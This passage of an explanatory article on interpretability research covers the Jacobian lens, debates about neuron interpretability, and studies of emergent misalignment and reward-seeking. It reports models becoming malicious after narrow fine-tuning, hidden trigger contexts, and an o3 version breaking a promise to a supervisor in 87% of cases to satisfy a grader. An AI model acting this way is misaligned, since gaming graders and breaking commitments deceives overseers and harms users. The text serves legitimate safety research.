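In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the rival explanations. The paper therefore also recommends that they report uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, they should publish all of them instead of picking one.

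Researchers can also choose between explanations by the criteria that philosophers use for scientific theories, such as accuracy, precision and simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the proof method partly because it rewards all three. But simplicity doesn't always help researchers choose, since "only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple and both wrong. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

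Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network has different correct interpretations at different levels of abstraction, much as Marr's levels allow several descriptions of one adding circuit. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view that accepts even incompatible explanations if people can use them to predict and control the network. For the adding network, the five frequencies are enough to predict which ablations will do damage, whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. But to learn how the network combines the two numbers, we still have to find out which account is true.

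## A language model's unspoken step

Nobody can yet explain a whole large language model the way researchers have tried to explain the small networks that add, but researchers can study one step in one answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with 8. A person would probably think of a spider and then recall that it has eight legs. The model might do something similar, or it might have learned a direct link between webs and the number 8. The output is the same either way, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

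### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's researchers looked for a step of this kind in 2025, in the same work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which internal features contributed to the answer and by how much.

The researchers had trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, and the features came from this second network. Each feature is active on few inputs, which makes it easier to label. For each prompt, they fixed the model's attention at its values from the original run. With attention fixed, one feature's effect on another is a simple multiplication, so they could trace contributions back from "Austin" to the prompt. Features for "Dallas" and "state" led to features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming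 a capital to produce "Austin". Another path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

Because the researchers held the model's attention fixed, the graphs could not show why the model drew on the right words. The second network did not reproduce some of the original's activity, and the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covered a single prompt, so learning how general a step was required drawing and comparing many graphs.

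### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It lists the words that a model's activations at a given point tend to make it say, either next or later, and it does not need a second network.

For each token in a text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token it could print next.

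Halfway through the model, the list isn't yet in the right form for that last step, because later layers would normally still change it. The researchers therefore estimate what those layers do on average. They work out how a tiny change to each number in the middle list would change each number in the final list, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions in the text and over 1,000 texts like those used in training:

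*J* = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*middle

word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*middle)

*h* is the list of numbers, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. In effect, the lens replaces the remaining layers with one average table.

The averaging separates a concept's name from its use in a particular text. Suppose one of the 1,000 texts is a question about how many legs a spider has. In that text, strengthening a certain pattern of activation raises the score for "8" by 3, but in the other 999 it doesn't change that score. In every text it raises the score for "spider" by 1. The averages are 0.003 for "8" and 1 for "spider", so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

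An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and reads the middle list as if it were the final one. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a table to match the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip to the answer, so it doesn't help find the step before it.

On the web-spinning prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The lens's word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to print. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number at the top of the lens's list was 21 at one depth, 42 somewhat later and the answer, 49, only in the final layers, the same order in which a person would work them out.

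### From spider to ant

So far, we know only that "spider" can be decoded from the model's activations. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers replaced it with "ant". The lens gives each word a direction, a particular pattern of change in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would end up with 1 of spider and 5 of ant. They did this at every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

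They repeated the test on 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate fact, swapping each fact for a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the gap between Haiku and the others could be due to chance.

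These swaps might have worked only because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", so that inserting the animal also inserted the answer. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, at different depths in the model. If both swaps worked through the answer, they should take effect at the same depth. In the trials where the swap had worked in Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap typically took effect about 17% earlier. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal before it has the number.

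The same method changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" when the model began that second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

The researchers also tested whether one internal word can serve several purposes, which a single attribution graph could not show. They swapped "France" for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to fit China. The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to this shared use, and comes from a neuroscience term for information that many processes in the brain can use at once. But only 76 of 192 such swaps involving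 countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original word, and numbers had the lowest success rate. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

### A mediation test

The swaps show that the lens's directions can change an answer, but not that they are the main route from prompt to answer, because the model might represent "spider" in other ways that matter as much.

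Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it with different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all concepts. They split the result into a part inside what they call the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space consists of activations that are sums of positive amounts of a few word directions, at most 25 in this test. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation.

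They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part of the representation had the larger effect. The last two rows test for mediation. Later layers might work out "ant" from the part outside the J-space and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To block this route, the researchers held the relevant words in the J-space at the amounts they had in the original run. This matches the definition of Pearl's natural direct effect, in which the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. The direct effect is 6 points out of a total of 28, so the other 22 depended on the J-space changing.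 Those 22 points measure how much of the effect is lost when the route is blocked, so they include any interaction between the two parts and may differ from what the route can do alone.

The evidence doesn't establish that the J-space carries the whole step. The remaining 6% may come from a separate route, or from related words that the researchers left free to change. More importantly, even the best swap failed on about two prompts in five. The lens may have captured the concept badly in some of these cases, and in others the model may have reached the answer another way, for example by going directly from Dallas to Austin.

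The method is also partly circular, because the researchers chose the lens's directions for their effect on the model's output. Unsurprisingly, adding the "ant" direction makes the model more likely to output "ant". But nothing in how they computed that direction links it to the number 6.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to print. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model still classified the mood of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also coped better with school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have held internally.

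### One word, used and unused

The J-space can contain a word that affects one answer but not another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages, such as one in Spanish, with different tasks that all depended on the language. In each case, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
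| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers have inserted a French sentence | yes | yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so reading the activations alone would not have shown which answers depended on it. In the terms used for the monkeys' brains, the language was decodable in every task but had a causal effect in only some of them.

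Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares continuing the passage to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. The comparison is helpful, but the experiment doesn't show how the model kept writing in Spanish. The Spanish words were still in its input, and the swap did not alter them. Some other representation, which the lens did not identify, must have guided the continuation.

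In a related experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has used, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed the answer from F to S, but it had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

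In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic commissioned, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call these swaps "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". Stimulating place cells in mice came close, since the mice then behaved as if they were somewhere else. But the experimenters could only add a signal, and could not also remove the one for the mouse's real position while leaving everything else in its brain unchanged.

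Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that the J-space, like human introspection, gives access to only some of what produces behaviour. They cite the model whose explanation of a sum described carrying the 1, although it had added the numbers another way. So even when a word in the J-space is a real step towards one answer, the model's explanation of another answer may be made up.

### Tests outside Anthropic

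Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, first author of the 2023 study of the adding network, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) finds the evidence that Claude has a kind of working memory overwhelming, but not the evidence for every claim about its properties. Nanda considered another explanation for the answers to the two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might detect a general "Frenchness" in the prompt and, separately, that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model ever identifying the country. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well, but in Claude's middle layers swapping the country worked much better.

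With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. They report replicating the core claims, but the results for individual experiments were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to report | weak effect in the right direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | moderate success |
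| Swapping concepts in questions in other languages | replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most, because we would expect the same result if the swap inserted the answer itself. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could manage were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. Mistakes in the replication or a weaker model may explain the other failures. These explanations are plausible, but the best evidence for the spider step currently comes from models whose internals only Anthropic can inspect.

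A self-described beginner reported a clearer failure of the Jacobian lens on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The older logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next word at all 11 layers tested in one version and at 22 of 23 in the other. That test is slightly unfair to the Jacobian lens, which is meant to find words the model may say later, but the lens also did worse on words up to five places ahead. Fitting it on more text did not help. Neither test measures unspoken steps, and models this small may seldom take them, so the result is only weak evidence about Claude. It is still a reason not to assume that the lens will work on a new model.

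Nanda's main reservation is that the lens finds variables, such as "spider", but not the algorithm that computes them. A researcher can see that "spider" comes before "8" and that changing the first changes the second, but she can't see which parts of the network connect webs to spiders or how they retrieve the number of legs. The attribution graphs were at least an attempt to trace those connections.

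The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Many models split numbers into digits, so they may have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it. The lens would miss that direction. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe some extensions to longer phrases.

The limit was easy to notice in Qwen because some of its Chinese tokens express a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia often found tokens meaning "what does this mean" when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally pointed out the pun in that sentence, but when they pushed its activations away from those tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. They think the tokens may represent a procedure the model is about to carry out, which would be more than a variable. However, they chose the examples by hand, and they note that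 pushing activations can simply disrupt a model.

### How much do researchers understand?

The lens finds patterns spread across many of a model's units, or neurons. Researchers have usually studied such patterns because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known case, a neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

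In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misleading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of it. Cammarata calls the conclusion a working hypothesis and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

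Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and better-designed networks. Retraining the old image network with ordinary improvements, but no more neurons or data, made nearly every neuron in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs may also have started with one job and then taken on a related one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one job.

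Other researchers were less hopeful. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

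The figures of 90% and 0.01% are so far apart that they must measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings anyone can explain. Someone could know what every transistor in the 6502 chip does and still not know how the chip adds. Cammarata also studies how neurons connect and, according to *Media Monitor*, accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. The essay makes a reasonable case that researchers gave up on single neurons too early, but that case is about where research should start.

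A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons an explanation might have to include. It describes a technical paper in which Goodfire's researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested made its predictions only 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes needed for the same loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of how a model chose one word would include more neurons in larger models. A narrower question, such as why the model said 8 and not 6, might need only a few.

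## Insecure code and broad misbehaviour: from training to trait to output

The "spider" in Claude's activations lasts for part of one answer, but a change to a model's weights can affect every answer it gives. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

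### The same code for a different reason

In these training examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant did not mention it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount that after this training the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from insecure code to other bad behaviour emergent misalignment. They call an answer misaligned if it is harmful or malicious in ways the developers did not intend.

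A second language model judged the answers. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misbehaviour |
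|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | coding help | flawed code | yes |
| Secure | the same coding help | sound code | no |
| Educational | flawed code, for a purpose such as teaching | the same flawed code | almost none |

The secure set shows that training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The assistant's replies in the educational set are the same as in the insecure set, so flawed code is not enough either, and the cause must involve the request. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intention the replies imply. An assistant that writes flawed code for a teacher is being helpful, but one that gives it to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious.

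In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by adding an instruction to the start of each insecure example, leaving the rest unchanged, and then testing the model without the instruction. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented the misbehaviour from spreading, and so did an instruction saying that the assistant's code often has subtle errors. A very similar instruction, which said only that users often ask for code, did not help. Tan and colleagues think an instruction that accounts for the bad code makes it less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

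Models also became misaligned after training on a set with nothing harmful in it, in which the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same "evil" instruction worked on this set too. Malicious intent therefore seems too narrow a description of what the models pick up from the examples.

Later work also weakened the evidence from the educational control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. So in GPT-4.1 the teaching request had partly confined the misbehaviour to situations like those in training. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after training on the insecure set and 4.5–8.0% after training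 on the educational set, so the original contrast did not appear.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

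To compare the model before and after such training, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large stock, in this case 2.1 million. They then took three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was, on average, while the model processed 44 test questions, before and after the bad training.
2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o.
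3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent, and checked that subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced it.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, training on bad car advice raises the activity of an unpleasant character because that makes such advice more likely, and the character's other habits become more likely too.

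The toxic persona feature had become more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and this increase perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. This is better evidence than the ten features' ability to produce misalignment, since the researchers had chosen them for that ability. After training that rewarded bad answers, models that reason in writing also sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

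### Adding a trait and taking it away

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four downloadable models. Adding a single feature to one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35%. Features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model could lower the rate to about 1%.

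But the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In two of the four models, subtracting the strongest feature failed to realign the model across the different kinds of bad training. Adding a feature shows what it can do, and here its effect, at 62%, was larger than that of any of the training. The worm's touch neuron was similar under strong stimulation.

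Other researchers have looked for a common mediator in models trained differently. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations by subtracting the average during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on different bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

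Haseeb and Tahir (2026) then asked, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, which parts of the network produce such a direction. They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention. In three versions of a small model, each trained on a different kind of bad advice, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the same heads' output in the original model.

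Nadaf used four directions at each of several layers, which together form a "persona subspace". To find them, Nadaf ran the same answer through a model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activations came from how the prompt described the speaker. Even before any bad training, the directions for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped far more than chance would explain.

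| Change | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it | With a random change of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads restored, medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Five heads restored, financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Five heads restored, sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout the bad training | 27.7% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

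The five heads thus accounted for roughly 40% to 75% of the misalignment, though the test used only nine questions. Nadaf's results look more complete, but removing the subspace after the bad training eliminated only 36% of the model's misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for the trait to form but much less necessary for its expression afterwards. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining misalignment depended on other routes or whether removing the subspace after training was a weaker intervention.

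Removing the subspace during training also kept the model from giving the bad advice in its training set. The experiment may therefore have prevented the model from learning to give that advice, rather than from generalising it to other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. If so, narrow training should have little effect on a model with no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. This training may instead have worn away what the model had learned about being a helpful assistant.

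In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) deny that the model takes on a general evil character. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the bad training examples in the model's activations before it was trained on those examples. The trained model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the same content cut the misalignment by about half on average.

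They also found that models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. In one model, medical training had made 4.48% of answers misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced that share to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence against a single direction for misalignment. It is weaker evidence against personas, because Wang and colleagues had already found that different training sets activate different mixtures of persona features, and that insecure code produced the most unusual mixture. Closeness to the training data may predict where the misbehaviour appears, while the features describe its form. The correlation of −0.73 also slightly overstates the support for the theory, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up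 to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best layer.

Some of the basic measurements are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of good code were enough to realign a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast realignment, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also says that why narrow training has such broad effects is still contested.

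### Two answers to "why did it say that?"

A historical explanation of why the model suggested robbing a bank is that OpenAI's researchers had trained it on bad car advice. A constitutive explanation is that its toxic persona feature was unusually active.

From the historical answer, we can predict that a similar model trained on similar advice should develop similar problems, which can be avoided by cleaning the data or adding an inoculating instruction. The effect also depends on the model's state before training, much as a coin's effect depends on whether the turnstile is locked. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before bad training to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards.

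An explanation based on the model's present state is more useful to someone who has the model but may not know how it was trained. They can subtract the toxic persona feature without retraining the model, and may also detect problems that the usual questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of a training set was bad, the feature had already become more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

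Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can seem aligned on ordinary questions but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python strings. Another model, trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Such a model is in a different state from one that never had the training, much like a slug that has lost its sensitisation but relearns it after a few shocks.

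Examining a model's activations may help to find these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models in which an inoculating instruction had suppressed bad behaviour. Prompts brought the behaviour back most strongly when they produced activations similar to those the instruction produced. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the wording of the prompts did.

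Models with the same recorded training history can also end up in different states. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculating instruction about role-play. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random details of training. The researchers later told the copies to be funny when role-playing and asked their names. Some never said Hitler, while others said it up to 90% of the time.

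Skinner, who wanted to explain behaviour from history without inner states, could rightly reply that a complete history includes the random seed. Rerunning the training with the same seed ought to give much the same model. But nobody can tell from a seed which copy will call itself Hitler. To find out, one has to train the model and then either question it or look inside.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a mathematical theory of training that would do for neural networks what mechanics does for moving bodies. They compare this theory to physics and the study of what happens inside trained networks to biology, and expect each to help the other. The theory would mostly predict averages, so it might predict how often training produces a copy like the worst of these ten, but not which copy.

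### Whom does the model side with?

Researchers can also infer an internal state from behaviour alone, as Tolman did with his rats. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its users want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two kinds of model behave alike.

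Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages saying, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy of the model read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never what a model did, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared them:

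gap = rate of style A when the grader wants A and users want B − rate of style A when the grader wants B and users want A

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A fondness for style A cancels out, because it raises both rates.

An earlier version of the test, with documents about only one party, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Putting two parties in conflict blocks this inference. The researchers checked the new test on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because it had learned its role less well.

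They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The gaps changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In a further test, some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

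| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. In one transcript the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests did not pass, and broke the promise.

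The experiment supports a claim about an internal state because the same tendency appeared in three unrelated features of coding style, and the results for the three were closely correlated. Neal Miller made a similar argument for thirst. A separate test on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also supports the claim. In one of these models, the average gap in favour of the grader for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the documents never mentioned the kind of cheating the model had learned.

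But the test can't show what the model ultimately aims at. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself would behave the same way here as one that seeks approval to keep its training from changing some other aim. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to its grader, since the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. The researchers had to adjust their method many times to get reliable results, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

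An experimenter who knew where a model represents its grader could change that representation directly. Højmark and colleagues cite work of this kind by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. The model's activations differed between tasks where cheating was easy and tasks where it was hard, and the difference became clearer during training. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward.
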